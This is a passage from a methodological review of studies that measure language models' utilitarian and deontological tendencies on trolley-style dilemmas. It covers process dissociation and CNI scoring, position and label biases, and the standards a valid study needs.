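A model may prefer a third option in a dilemma that seems to offer only two. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed solution to two-option dilemmas and tested 15 models. Some of the commercial models chose the compromise about half the time or more. The original options appeared as A and B and the new ones as C and D, so a bias toward later options might explain part of the change. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since a compromise is often a sensible answer to a practical problem.

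Philosophers have a good reason to exclude the compromise. The footbridge case distinguishes moral theories only because there is no time to call for help and no brake to pull, so someone who proposes a brake has avoided the question. Forced choice is also realistic for some uses of AI. Huang points out that models already screen content and grade other models' outputs, tasks that require a yes or no. A person asking for advice about a dying parent doesn't need a yes-or-no answer, and a model that always chose the utilitarian option in a forced-choice test might still advise that person to talk to a doctor first.

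## What a stable answer would and would not show

If a researcher removes every artifact described so far, the model never refuses, and it gives the same verdict whichever option is printed first, under any labels, in every fair paraphrase, and when it answers in its own words. Its score is then highly reliable, but "utilitarian" or "deontological" may still be the wrong name for what the score measures. That depends on the score's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is named after. Psychologists have argued about the construct validity of trolley answers for more than a decade, mostly with evidence from people.

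### Accepting a sacrifice and caring about everyone

Someone who would push the man off the footbridge has set aside only the rule against killing, and need not share the impartial utilitarian aim of doing the most good for everyone. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, point out that such a person might still hold strict rules about lying or property and put family and country first. Egoists reject conventional moral rules too, as *Sidetracked by trolleys* notes, and they have no interest in the general good.

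If choosing the utilitarian option expresses impartial concern, people who choose it often should show more of that concern elsewhere. Kahane and colleagues tested this with dilemmas like the footbridge case in four online studies, each with 190 to 283 Americans. People who endorsed more sacrifices scored higher on a measure of psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29) and were more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account (0.25). They also said they would give slightly less of an imaginary $100 bonus to people in poor countries (−0.12), although this link disappeared after adjustment for psychopathy. Endorsing more sacrifices was unrelated to views on whether rich people owe help to poor countries.

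Some participants may have cared about the general good but doubted that foreign aid works, so in the last study Kahane and colleagues told participants that the impartial choice would do more good, for example by saving several children abroad instead of one at home. The correlation with the sacrificial dilemmas was still only 0.04. With 232 participants, a true correlation of 0.2 or more would rarely produce a result so close to zero.

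The evidence for an antisocial streak is weaker than this null result. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation between people, and the link with psychopathy did not appear in the third study. The only test of real behavior, in which participants could donate part of a $1 bonus, was uninformative. The amount they gave was unrelated to their sacrificial judgments, impartial judgments or psychopathy scores, but since 41% gave nothing, the sums may have been too small to reveal a difference.

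Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, disagreed about both the word "utilitarian" and the data. They call a judgment utilitarian if it favors the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. By that definition, a trolley score can correctly be called utilitarian, but it describes only the verdicts and can't support a claim about anyone's moral outlook.

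They also found that philosophers who call themselves utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to endorse sacrifices. This shows that the theory affects the answers, but not that anyone who endorses sacrifices holds the theory. As The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* explains, that inference would assume that other people endorse sacrifices for the same reasons as philosophers do. Conway and colleagues' strongest reply uses a method called process dissociation, which separates two reasons for choosing the utilitarian option.

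### Whether the critique applies to models

The conceptual part of the critique applies unchanged to models. A model that endorses the push has set aside one rule in one kind of case, and its answer doesn't show whether it would count a stranger's welfare as equal to a user's.

The correlations with psychopathy describe differences among people, and there is no reason to expect a model that endorses the push to resemble a person who does. Researchers can still use the same test to check whether a model's answers about sacrificial harm match its answers about impartial helping. Most of the models that Marraffini and colleagues tested were utilitarian about helping but not about harming, so footbridge cases alone would have made them look simply deontological.

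Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, provide a sharper test, because they measured the same models under two conditions. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, judged dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies that discussed each case for six rounds. In groups, all six became more willing to accept direct harm for a greater benefit. If impartial concern were behind this shift, both parts of the Oxford scale should have risen with it. In GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ, the two parts moved in opposite directions. (The published table and text disagree about which part rose, but the parts diverge on either reading.)

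A stable score may also reflect a model's instructions as much as the model itself. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one programmed with deontological principles and the other with utilitarian ones. A validation study confirmed that each reliably argued for its assigned side. Both chatbots could pass a consistency test and receive opposite labels, even though they run on the same model.

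### Famous dilemmas in the training text

Language models learn from text that discusses the trolley problem at length, and the usual verdict in that text is to pull the lever but not to push the man. GPT-4o gave those answers when Himmelreich described both cases in full. A model that distinguishes redirecting a threat from using a person as a means would answer this way, and so would a model that repeats the most common published verdict. Testing more paraphrases of the same two cases would not distinguish between these two models.

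Wasson and colleagues draw a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the moral content of the case. They note that training a model to predict the next token does not require it to weigh any values.

A verdict learned from text can still be meaningful, since people also learn their morals from parents and books. It matters more whether the model extends the verdict correctly to cases that nobody has discussed. Researchers can test this by keeping the familiar setting and changing the structure. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a footbridge case in which the man is already falling into the trolley's path and a bystander could grab his arm. Saving him is now the deontological option, and letting him fall saves the five people on the track. A model that had only learned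 to leave the man on the footbridge alone would let him fall, and a researcher would record a utilitarian choice.

Any published set of dilemmas becomes a less useful test once models have trained on it. The best-known sets for separating moral tendencies date from 2013 and 2017. Some dilemmas in the 2017 set come from widely publicized events, such as an American doctor with Ebola returning to the United States in 2014, so a model may have read the public debate as well as the dilemma.

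### Process dissociation

A person may choose the utilitarian option because they care a lot about the outcome or because they care little about doing harm. The usual score can't distinguish these reasons, since choosing one option counts as rejecting the other. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) addressed this by adding a second kind of dilemma.

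In **incongruent** dilemmas, such as the trolley cases, a harmful act produces the better outcome, so it is acceptable under utilitarian reasoning but not under the moral rule. In **congruent** dilemmas, a similar harmful act, such as pushing the man to prevent damage to the trolley, does not produce the better outcome, so it is unacceptable under both.

The method assumes that with probability U a response follows the outcome. Otherwise, with probability D, the respondent rejects the harm whatever its outcome. If neither applies, the respondent accepts the harm. The rates of rejection are therefore:

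- congruent: U + (1 − U)D
- incongruent: (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U. Dividing the incongruent rate by 1 − U then gives D.

| Respondent | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always says "no" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |

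Models A and B both choose the utilitarian option in 60% of incongruent dilemmas, so an ordinary trolley questionnaire would give them the same score. But Model A usually accepts harm only when the harm helps, while Model B accepts harm just as often when it achieves nothing, so Model B's choices do not depend on outcomes.

Conway and colleagues used this method to answer Kahane. In their data, antisocial people had a lower D but not a higher U. Ordinary scoring had made them look more utilitarian because they objected less to harm. This explains the link with psychopathy without implying that everyone who accepts a sacrifice is indifferent to the victim. Conway and colleagues also found that people's sacrificial judgments partly reflected a moral concern to minimize harm. Conway and Gawronski's earlier experiments support treating the two tendencies as separate. A distracting mental task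 lowered only U, and a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised only D.

The last two rows of the table show why D must be interpreted carefully when the respondent is a language model. A program that answers "no" to everything gets U = 0 and D = 1, the profile of a perfect deontologist. A coin-flipper gets D = 0.5, which looks like a moderate respect for moral rules. Counterbalancing the question doesn't solve this. If half the questions ask whether to do the harmful act and half ask whether to refrain from it, the first program rejects the harm half the time in both kinds of dilemma, so its D falls to 0.5, the same as the coin-flipper's. U is correctly zero in all these cases, so a high U is better evidence than a high D that a model is responding to content.

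A respondent who always follows the outcome creates the opposite problem, because U is then 1 and D is undefined (zero divided by zero). Lyu and colleagues excluded five people from their two studies for giving only utilitarian responses. Excluding a few people out of hundreds matters little, but a study of ten decisive models might have to drop the most utilitarian ones.

Even a D that reflects real sensitivity to harm does not show that a model holds a particular moral theory. Conway et al. (2024) state in *Is it fair to kill one to save five?* that U and D describe patterns of response, not philosophical commitments.

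### Separating norms from inaction

In every process dissociation dilemma, the moral rule forbids an act, so a respondent who follows the rule and one who simply prefers to do nothing give identical answers. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues separated the two in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* by adding dilemmas in which a norm requires an act. Their CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

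In one set, a hospital director is responsible for a student with a rare virus. In two versions, the director could give her a medication that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her, which a norm forbids. In the other two, the director could send her home from quarantine for treatment that would save her life, which a norm requires, although the virus might then spread. In each pair, the virus kills children and the elderly in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

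The response follows the consequences with probability C. If it does not, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

| Norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | Greater than costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Forbids the act | Smaller than costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
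| Requires the act | Greater than costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Requires the act | Smaller than costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

A program that always answers "no" to "Would you do this?" never acts, so all four probabilities of action are zero. The first minus the second equals C, so C is 0. The fourth minus the second equals (1 − C)N, so N is also 0. The second equation then reduces to 1 − I = 0, so I is 1.

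| Respondent | U | D | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always follows the norm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always follows the outcome | 1 | undefined | 1 | undefined | undefined |

Process dissociation gives the first two respondents identical scores, but the CNI model separates them. The CNI model also gives the coin-flipper an N of 0, whereas process dissociation gives it a D half as large as a deontologist's.

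An I of 1 could still reflect either omission bias or a bias toward the word "no". Asking half the questions in reverse would distinguish the two, because the program that always says "no" would then act half the time and get an I of 0.5. Gawronski and Ng accept that even a true preference for inaction might come from the deontological principle "first, do no harm".

The psychologists Baron and Goodwin have criticized the CNI model for depending on what they call perverse responses, which go against both the norm and the better outcome. Gawronski and Ng object to the term but agree that the I parameter can't be estimated reliably for a respondent who never gives such answers, and that the model has no solution for one who always follows the norm or always follows the outcome. Decisive language models are likely to cause this problem often. A simpler method, the CAN algorithm, avoids it by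 using differences between rates of acting. It subtracts the rate when costs are greater from the rate when benefits are greater, and the rate when a norm forbids the act from the rate when a norm requires it. In studies of people, however, these scores are often highly correlated, so an effect on one can create a false effect on another.

Another criticism is that participants sometimes disagree with the researchers about which norm or outcome a dilemma involves. Gawronski and Ng reply that the parameters measure rule-conforming judgments, which match a rule, and not rule-following judgments, which someone reaches by thinking about the rule. (By contrast, *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* describes C, N and I as successive steps in a person's thinking.) Their reply defends the CNI model as a description of behavior, but it also limits what a high N can show.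 A language model with an N of 1 would reliably conform to the norm, but that would not show that it was committed to the norm.

For people, there is some evidence that N predicts behavior outside the dilemmas. Gawronski and Ng describe two experiments in which participants could earn more by lying about how many of 70 coin flips they had correctly guessed. People with a higher N lied less, whether the money went to themselves or to charity. People with a higher C did not lie more for charity, although concern for the greater good might have led them to. Across studies, C had no established link with impartial beneficence, and people high in psychopathy had a lower C. Kahane's doubt about the utilitarian label therefore still partly applies when the two tendencies are measured separately.

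Keshmirian and colleagues gave the CNI dilemmas to their six models, but their main results compare ratings across the four types of dilemma instead of estimating the parameters. When they pooled the models, group discussion significantly raised ratings only where the act was both beneficial and required by a norm. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, but the CNI equations don't support that interpretation well. If C alone rose, acting should increase at least as much where the act is beneficial but forbidden, because the norm had kept acting less likely there. Ratings are not probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but the finding is weak evidence that the models became more sensitive to consequences.

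### Consistency without validity

A program that always says "no" is perfectly consistent under paraphrase and reordering, so consistency isn't enough for validity. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind showed that a working model can also be consistent without being valid. They had Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, argue about 156 dilemmas from classic literature, then trained it to produce the kinds of arguments it judged to be better.

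| Gemma-4 4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and much less sensitive to order, but no better at judging. The changes in the last two rows are small. The model scored its own acceptance of framing, but scores from a larger model that did not change during the study also rose, by 4.3 percentage points. The fall on fables was 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.8.

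Even the gain in consistency did not extend to every task. When the trained model had to pick the better of two arguments, it failed to choose the same winner in both orders for 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5% before training. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt cut the flips caused by option order to 2.1%, so a researcher who checked only option order would have preferred this version to both of the others. But its acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%.

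A stricter kind of consistency concerns how judgments fit together. If a model says that wrong A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, it should also say that A is worse than C. This property is called transitivity, and without it no ranking can represent the model's choices. Wasson and colleagues tested their five models' choices among seven kinds of wrong against three standards:

| Standard | Sets of choices that met it (of 60) |
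|---|---|
| The more probable choice in every pair fits one ranking | 36 |
| Every choice fits one ranking with at least 90% probability | 8 |
| The choices fit a mixture of several rankings | 13 |

The models' choices clearly had some structure, although Wasson and colleagues emphasize the failures. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 produced a ranking, which is far more than chance would produce. Seven wrongs form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or 2,097,152, possible patterns of choices, and only 5,040 of them correspond to a ranking. A model that chose at random would therefore produce a ranking about once in 416 sets.

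That structure need not be moral. Suppose a researcher always lists the two wrongs in alphabetical order. A model that always calls the first one worse will rank the wrongs alphabetically, which is perfectly transitive, and will reverse the ranking when the researcher swaps the options. Grok's reversal in the same study was a less extreme version of this. Wasson and colleagues accept that weighing values requires transitivity, but that transitivity does not prove a model is weighing values. Passing the test would not show which theory a model follows either, since a deontologist and a utilitarian can both rank wrongs.

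*Incoherent by Design?* comes closer to testing commitment to a theory. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum prompted three small open models to apply deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, one at a time. They checked whether a model's answers to three related questions about each scenario were logically consistent. The contradiction rate ranged from near zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. A model that contradicts itself at the high end of that range cannot be applying the theory it was given.

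The 78% is the worst case, and some of the contradictions may not show real inconsistency. The three questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so different answers could sometimes be right, and the AI agents and human annotators could have made errors in the translation into logic. A low contradiction rate would also be hard to interpret, because a model that only lists considerations on each side will rarely contradict itself.

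## Which reported differences between models survive

Two models' scores can differ in a way worth knowing about even if "utilitarian" is the wrong name for what the scores measure. But some reported differences appear only under one form of the question. A reader can hold any such difference to four conditions:

1. It keeps its sign, so the same model scores higher under every equivalent form of the question.
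2. It exceeds the spread between forms, so the average gap is larger than the standard deviation of the gap from one form to the next.
3. It does not come from non-response, so the gap remains however the missing answers would have turned out.
4. It recurs on new dilemmas and on later dates.

The second condition uses the spread of the gap between the models rather than the spread of each model's score, because a wording that lowers both scores by 20 points doesn't change the gap.

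The table gives the share of utilitarian options for two invented models on the same dilemmas.

| Form of the question | Model P | Model Q | Gap (P − Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?", "yes" printed first | 72% | 55% | +17 |
| "Do you approve?", "no" printed first | 64% | 57% | +7 |
| "Do you oppose?", "yes" printed first | 40% | 61% | −21 |
| "Do you oppose?", "no" printed first | 48% | 59% | −11 |
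| Average | 56% | 58% | −2 |

A team that used only the first form would report that P is more utilitarian than Q by 17 points, while a team that used only the third would report that Q is more utilitarian by 21. The difference fails the first two conditions because it changes sign between forms and its average of 2 points is small relative to its standard deviation of 17. P's scores vary mainly because it tends to answer "yes" and to choose the answer printed first.

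The 17-point difference may not hold even on the first form. Suppose Q left 20% of those questions unanswered, and its 55% was calculated over all the questions, including the unanswered ones. If Q had answered them all, its rate could have been anywhere from 55% to 75%, a range that includes P's 72%. Some scoring rules hide this problem by counting missing answers as choices. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning about harm, records every refusal or unreadable reply as the scenario's default outcome, on the ground that inaction has foreseeable consequences. In its footbridge scenario, the default is that the five people die, so a model that refuses more often will look more deontological.

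Now suppose the researchers repeat all four forms a month later with new dilemmas, and the average gap is +3. The sign has changed again, so they can't report a difference between P and Q. The models could still differ by an amount too small to distinguish from noise.

### Whether two models share a scale

The four conditions assume that a given score means the same thing for both models, which is doubtful for ratings. The table shows two more invented models, with stances on a scale from −1 (deontological) to +1 (utilitarian).

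| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.13 |
| Model S | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.03 |

R and S prefer the same course in every dilemma and rank the dilemmas in the same order, yet averaging their ratings classifies R as deontological and S as slightly utilitarian. This difference may arise only because S avoids the ends of the rating scale.

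Huang warns that the stance scale in his study is a "within-model" coordinate, so a step of 0.1 may not represent the same strength of preference in Claude as in GPT. His data can therefore show that a model leans further toward the utilitarian option in one dilemma than in another, but they can't be used to rank models by average stance. He also plots people's choice rates beside the models' stances, but only as context.

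Models' rankings of the dilemmas are safer to compare than their average scores, because stretching or compressing the rating scale doesn't change a ranking. Huang found that the models largely agreed on which dilemmas favored the utilitarian option more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, stayed within an average of 0.13 of the panel's mean stance. Gemini 3 Flash ranked the dilemmas differently, and its ranking stayed consistent across the equivalent rating questions. This difference in ranking is better evidence of a real difference between models than a gap between their averages.

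It has not clearly met the fourth condition, though. Gemini 3 Flash's stances correlated at only 0.70 between two ways of accessing the model, and only the two Gemini models received an extra line of format instructions. A reader would want to see the same unusual order on new dilemmas before treating it as a lasting trait.

### Reasoning models are more utilitarian

This claim does not hold as a general rule. Its broadest support comes from Samway and colleagues, who compared six reasoning models with their closest standard counterparts on the self-driving-car dilemmas. In the table, higher scores mean more choices that save the larger group, or more consequentialist reasons.

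| Standard model and its reasoning counterpart | Choices | Change | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.58 to 0.87 | +0.29 | −0.08 to +0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.74 to 0.99 | +0.25 | −0.12 to −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, QwQ 32B | 0.77 to 0.93 | +0.16 | −0.09 to +0.18 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning off and on | 0.92 to 0.94 | +0.02 | −0.04 to +0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | 0.94 to 0.96 | +0.02 | +0.09 to +0.05 |
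| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off and on | 0.95 to 1.00 | +0.05 | −0.23 to −0.01 |

All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than the models they were paired with, and five of the six gave more consequentialist reasons. Both average differences are barely statistically significant (p = 0.043 for choices and 0.041 for reasons). Six pairs is a small sample, and three of them depend on DeepSeek R1 or models distilled from it.

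The large gains all came from models that started with low scores. A model that picks by position scores 0.5 on this measure, so Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.58, may have been ignoring the content of most scenarios. Its counterpart, at 0.87, may have read the scenarios more reliably without having different values. The two Qwen 3 pairs are the cleanest comparison because each uses one model with reasoning switched on or off. Their gains were 0.02 and 0.05, but those models had little room to rise, so these results don't rule out a larger effect elsewhere.

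Samway and colleagues also prompted the two groups differently, asking the standard models to reason step by step before deciding and the reasoning models only for a decision. So the table compares two kinds of reasoning, and provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning compared with none. Asking a standard model to reason first made its stated reasons more deontological, while models trained to reason gave more consequentialist ones.

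The trolley results don't support the claim either. In the lever case, Himmelreich found that once the prompt described the case, the reasoning models gave steadier answers but not more utilitarian ones. In the footbridge case, o3-mini endorsed the push more often than GPT-4o under all four main wordings, but the gap ranged from 2 to 71 points. Its average of 32 is smaller than its standard deviation of 35, so the difference meets the first condition but not the second. Under one wording, the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini also endorsed the push more often than either reasoning model.

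There is less evidence on newer models, and it suggests that reasoning has a small effect. In Huang's study, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning from off to the maximum moved its stance by only 0.06, although its ratings became more consistent. In Madur's comparison of five frontier models, reasoning changed at most 9% of verdicts.

### Larger models are less utilitarian, or less deontological

In Samway and colleagues' data, smaller models tended to give more consequentialist reasons than larger models in the same family, as Gemma 3 4B did compared with Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suggest that smaller models may get less safety training. Across all the models, though, how consequentialist a model's reasons were did not correlate significantly with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.23, p = 0.22).

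They then separated the scenarios by group size and report that more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups were unequal and more deontological ones when they were equal. This is not a measurement artifact, because counting lives gives no reason to choose either group when both are the same size. But anyone making a claim about larger models has to specify which kind of scenario it covers. The evidence for the two trends is weaker than it looks, because the very large test statistic in the paper seems to come from comparing the two kinds of scenario with each other, which would not show that the difference grows with capability.

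The other evidence on size comes from two studies of how closely models match people. The earlier one, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), gave 52 models up to 50,000 of the self-driving-car scenarios each and measured nine preferences, such as saving more lives over fewer. It computed each model's distance from the average human preferences. The GPT-4 models came closest, at 0.6 to 0.8, and Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.7 to 0.8. Smaller models scored 1.2 to 1.5. Updates did not reliably bring a model closer.

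In 2026, Takemoto extended the comparison to 75 model configurations and fitted a power law in which a model's distance from people is proportional to its size to the power −0.10. A tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the distance by about 21%. Reasoning models were also closer to people, but mainly among small models. His fitted equation implies that reasoning brings a model of 10 billion parameters about 20% closer and one of 500 billion hardly any closer.

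Neither study shows that size makes a model more or less utilitarian, because both measure how far a model is from people without recording the direction. People's preference for saving more lives was 0.6 or 0.7 on this scale, while the GPT-4 models were above 0.9. A GPT-4 successor could therefore move closer to people by giving less weight to the number of lives, while a model at 0.3 could do so by giving it more. A small model that picks answers by their position will also be far from people whatever its values, so part of the power law may reflect larger models' ability to follow the scenario.

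### Whether the 52-model study fixed the scenarios

In the earlier car study, saving the larger group was "Case 1" about three quarters of the time, and most of the other contrasts were also unbalanced. bin Ahmad and Takemoto write that they generated scenarios by their previous method, and they mention no correction in their methods section. They also reused the old results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, so the results for at least those four models come from unbalanced scenarios. The 2026 study, which also relies on the 2024 method, cites Oh and Demberg only for the point that other prompts might give different numbers.

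Some results survive the imbalance because its effect is limited. A model that always answers "Case 1" gets a measured preference for the larger group of +0.5 (75% minus 25%), and one that always answers "Case 2" gets −0.5. A preference outside that range must depend on the content of the scenarios. The GPT-4 models' scores above 0.9 and the GPT-4o models' 0.7 therefore reflect a real preference for saving more lives, though perhaps not of exactly that size. The scores of −0.3 for PaLM 2 and Llama 3.1 8B could come entirely from a bias toward the label "Case 2".

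The contrast between passengers and pedestrians is the least reliable. In the old scenarios, each group always appeared under the same label, so a bias toward one label could by itself produce any value from −1 to +1. Some of the largest changes in the study involve this contrast. Two early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7), and a later version strongly favored pedestrians (+0.7). If the scenarios were still unbalanced, the update may have changed the model's label bias rather than how it treats pedestrians.

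Three Claude models (Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku) favored less fit people over fitter people, lower-status people over higher-status people, women over men, and humans over pets. A tendency to choose "Case 2" would shift all four preferences in these directions. It can't fully explain them, because the preferences for women (0.7) and for humans (0.9) exceed 0.5, the most that this tendency could produce.

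bin Ahmad and Takemoto also conclude that models are more extreme than people, with a stronger utilitarian bias. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still repeats the similar conclusion of the 2024 study. But the human figure is an average over millions of people who disagree. One person who always saved the larger group would score 1.0, just as a consistent model does. A fair comparison would set each model against individual people.

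### Models prefer saving more lives

This preference survives for the more capable models. Samway and colleagues found scores of 0.92 to 1.00 for the Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models, far above the 0.5 that position alone would produce. The GPT-4 results, which come from a different set of scenarios, are similar.

The smaller models do much worse. The table gives flip rates from Oh and Demberg's balanced scenarios about the number of lives, where random answers would flip 75% of the time.

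| Flipped answers, number of lives | Average over seven changes | Contents swapped | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 66% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 75% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 65% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 16% | 73% |

Mistral flipped its choice 65% of the time when the contents of the options were swapped, which suggests that it was mostly following the order in which they were printed. Oh and Demberg credit it with some preference for saving more lives because its average flip rate was fairly low, but that average is misleading because most of the seven changes it covers left the order of the options alone. Only Llama 3.1 70B kept its preference when the contents were swapped, and even it came close to chance when the labels appeared out of sequence.

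A preference for saving more lives is weak evidence that a model is utilitarian, since many deontologists would also save the larger group when a car will kill someone whichever way it goes.

### Models accept the lever and reject the push

Half of this claim survives. All four of Himmelreich's models endorsed pulling the lever more often than pushing the man under each of the four main wordings, and for every model the average gap is larger than its standard deviation. Missing answers can't explain the gap on the original prompt. Even if every missing footbridge answer had been a Yes, o3-mini would have endorsed pushing the man 88% of the time, compared with 100% for pulling the lever, and o3 60%, compared with 86%.

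The earlier study by Pfeffer and colleagues found a result in the same direction in GPT-4o and o1-mini, so the result has appeared on two dates. But both studies used the same two famous stories, and all five models came from OpenAI. It remains untested whether these models distinguish redirecting a threat from using a person as a means in unfamiliar cases.

The second half, that models reject the push, holds under every wording only for GPT-4o. Each of the other three models endorsed the push in 43% or more of its replies under at least one wording.

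### Models reject instrumental harm more than people do

This pattern probably held for many models from 2023 and 2024. Most models with usable scores in the Greatest Good Benchmark showed it, and a tendency to agree with statements would have weakened it. The new statements also gave roughly similar averages.

The models answered six versions of the instructions while people answered one, so it is unknown whether the gap would keep the same direction if people's instructions varied too. If the averages included the zeros recorded for refusals, part of the gap may also come from those refusals. The models Cheung and colleagues tested also sided with the rule more often than people did, but in those dilemmas a preference for inaction would often produce the same answers. Until someone repeats the comparison with newer models and balanced statements, the difference should be reported in the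 past tense.

### Groups of models are more utilitarian than single ones

Keshmirian and colleagues compared single models with groups of copies. The copies in each group worked toward a shared judgment, then each privately gave a final rating, from 1 to 7, of how acceptable the harmful course of action was. Earlier experiments with people found that groups accept more harm for the greater good than individuals do.

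The shift appeared in personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm a victim directly. The estimated effect was 0.594 in log-odds, which means the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for models working alone. If 30% of the ratings from a model working alone were above 4, about 44% of a group's ratings would be. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those that involve flipping a switch.

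| Model | Shift from solo to group (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

The narrow finding, that these models accept direct harm more readily after discussion, survives fairly well. Ratings rose in all six models, and less than 3% of the data were invalid ratings. Each model is compared with itself, which avoids the problem of models using the rating scale differently. A general tendency to give higher ratings after a long conversation is a less likely explanation, because it should have raised ratings in the impersonal dilemmas as well.

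The published errors understate the uncertainty about how the shift would carry over to new dilemmas, because the statistical model allows the baseline rating to vary between dilemmas but assumes that discussion has the same effect on all of them. Six rounds of discussion also give a group much more text to work with than a single reply does. Having one model review its own answer six times would show whether the presence of other copies matters. Because the two halves of the Oxford scale moved in opposite directions in three of the models, "more willing to accept direct harm" describes the shift better than "more utilitarian".

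### How current the comparisons are

The results on reasoning pairs, the lever and footbridge, the number of lives, instrumental harm and group discussion all come from superseded models. Two studies extend further into 2026, but their results can't simply be used to update the rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and four other models between January and April. Their method needs the probability of each possible next word, so they had to leave out Claude and switch reasoning off. Huang tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, but on a scale meant for comparisons within a single model. There appear to be no published tests of this kind yet for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so any claim that one of them is more utilitarian than another is unsupported.

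## Standards for a valid study

A team testing newer models can avoid most of the problems in the earlier studies, and most of the fixes cost little. The table lists eight requirements, with rough costs for a study that sends its questions to models automatically.

| Requirement | Reason | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the prompts, scoring rules and planned analysis before collecting answers | A researcher who tries several prompts can report only the most striking result | Some hours of writing |
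| Ask about each dilemma in several equivalent wordings | One wording measures only the response to that wording | More calls, or fewer repeats of each question |
| Cross option order, labels and question polarity | Each can imitate a moral stance | Eight arrangements of each question |
| Report every refusal and evasion, with bounds | Dropping them can change which model looks more utilitarian | Some checking by hand |
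| Repeat the test on another date | The same model version can answer differently a week later | No extra calls if the team splits its repeats between dates |
| Log the model version, settings, reasoning tokens and server code | Without them, nobody can trace a change in the answers | A few lines of code |
| Write new dilemmas | Models may have learned the usual answers to famous ones | The most human work of any item here |
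| Calculate uncertainty over dilemmas, not calls | Repeating one dilemma says little about others | Wider intervals |

Preregistration, or publishing the study plan in advance, matters especially for language models because researchers can try another prompt in minutes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-analysis of research that used models to label data. By choosing the model and prompt, a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. A team that has preregistered can't quietly replace a bad prompt, so it should first test its prompts on dilemmas it will leave out of the study.

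Some direct evidence supports using new dilemmas. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, had people compare six models' moral reasoning with that of non-experts. On 12 published stories, every model did at least as well as the non-experts. On 12 new stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts. The new stories were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so either change could explain the reversal.

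### Sources of variance

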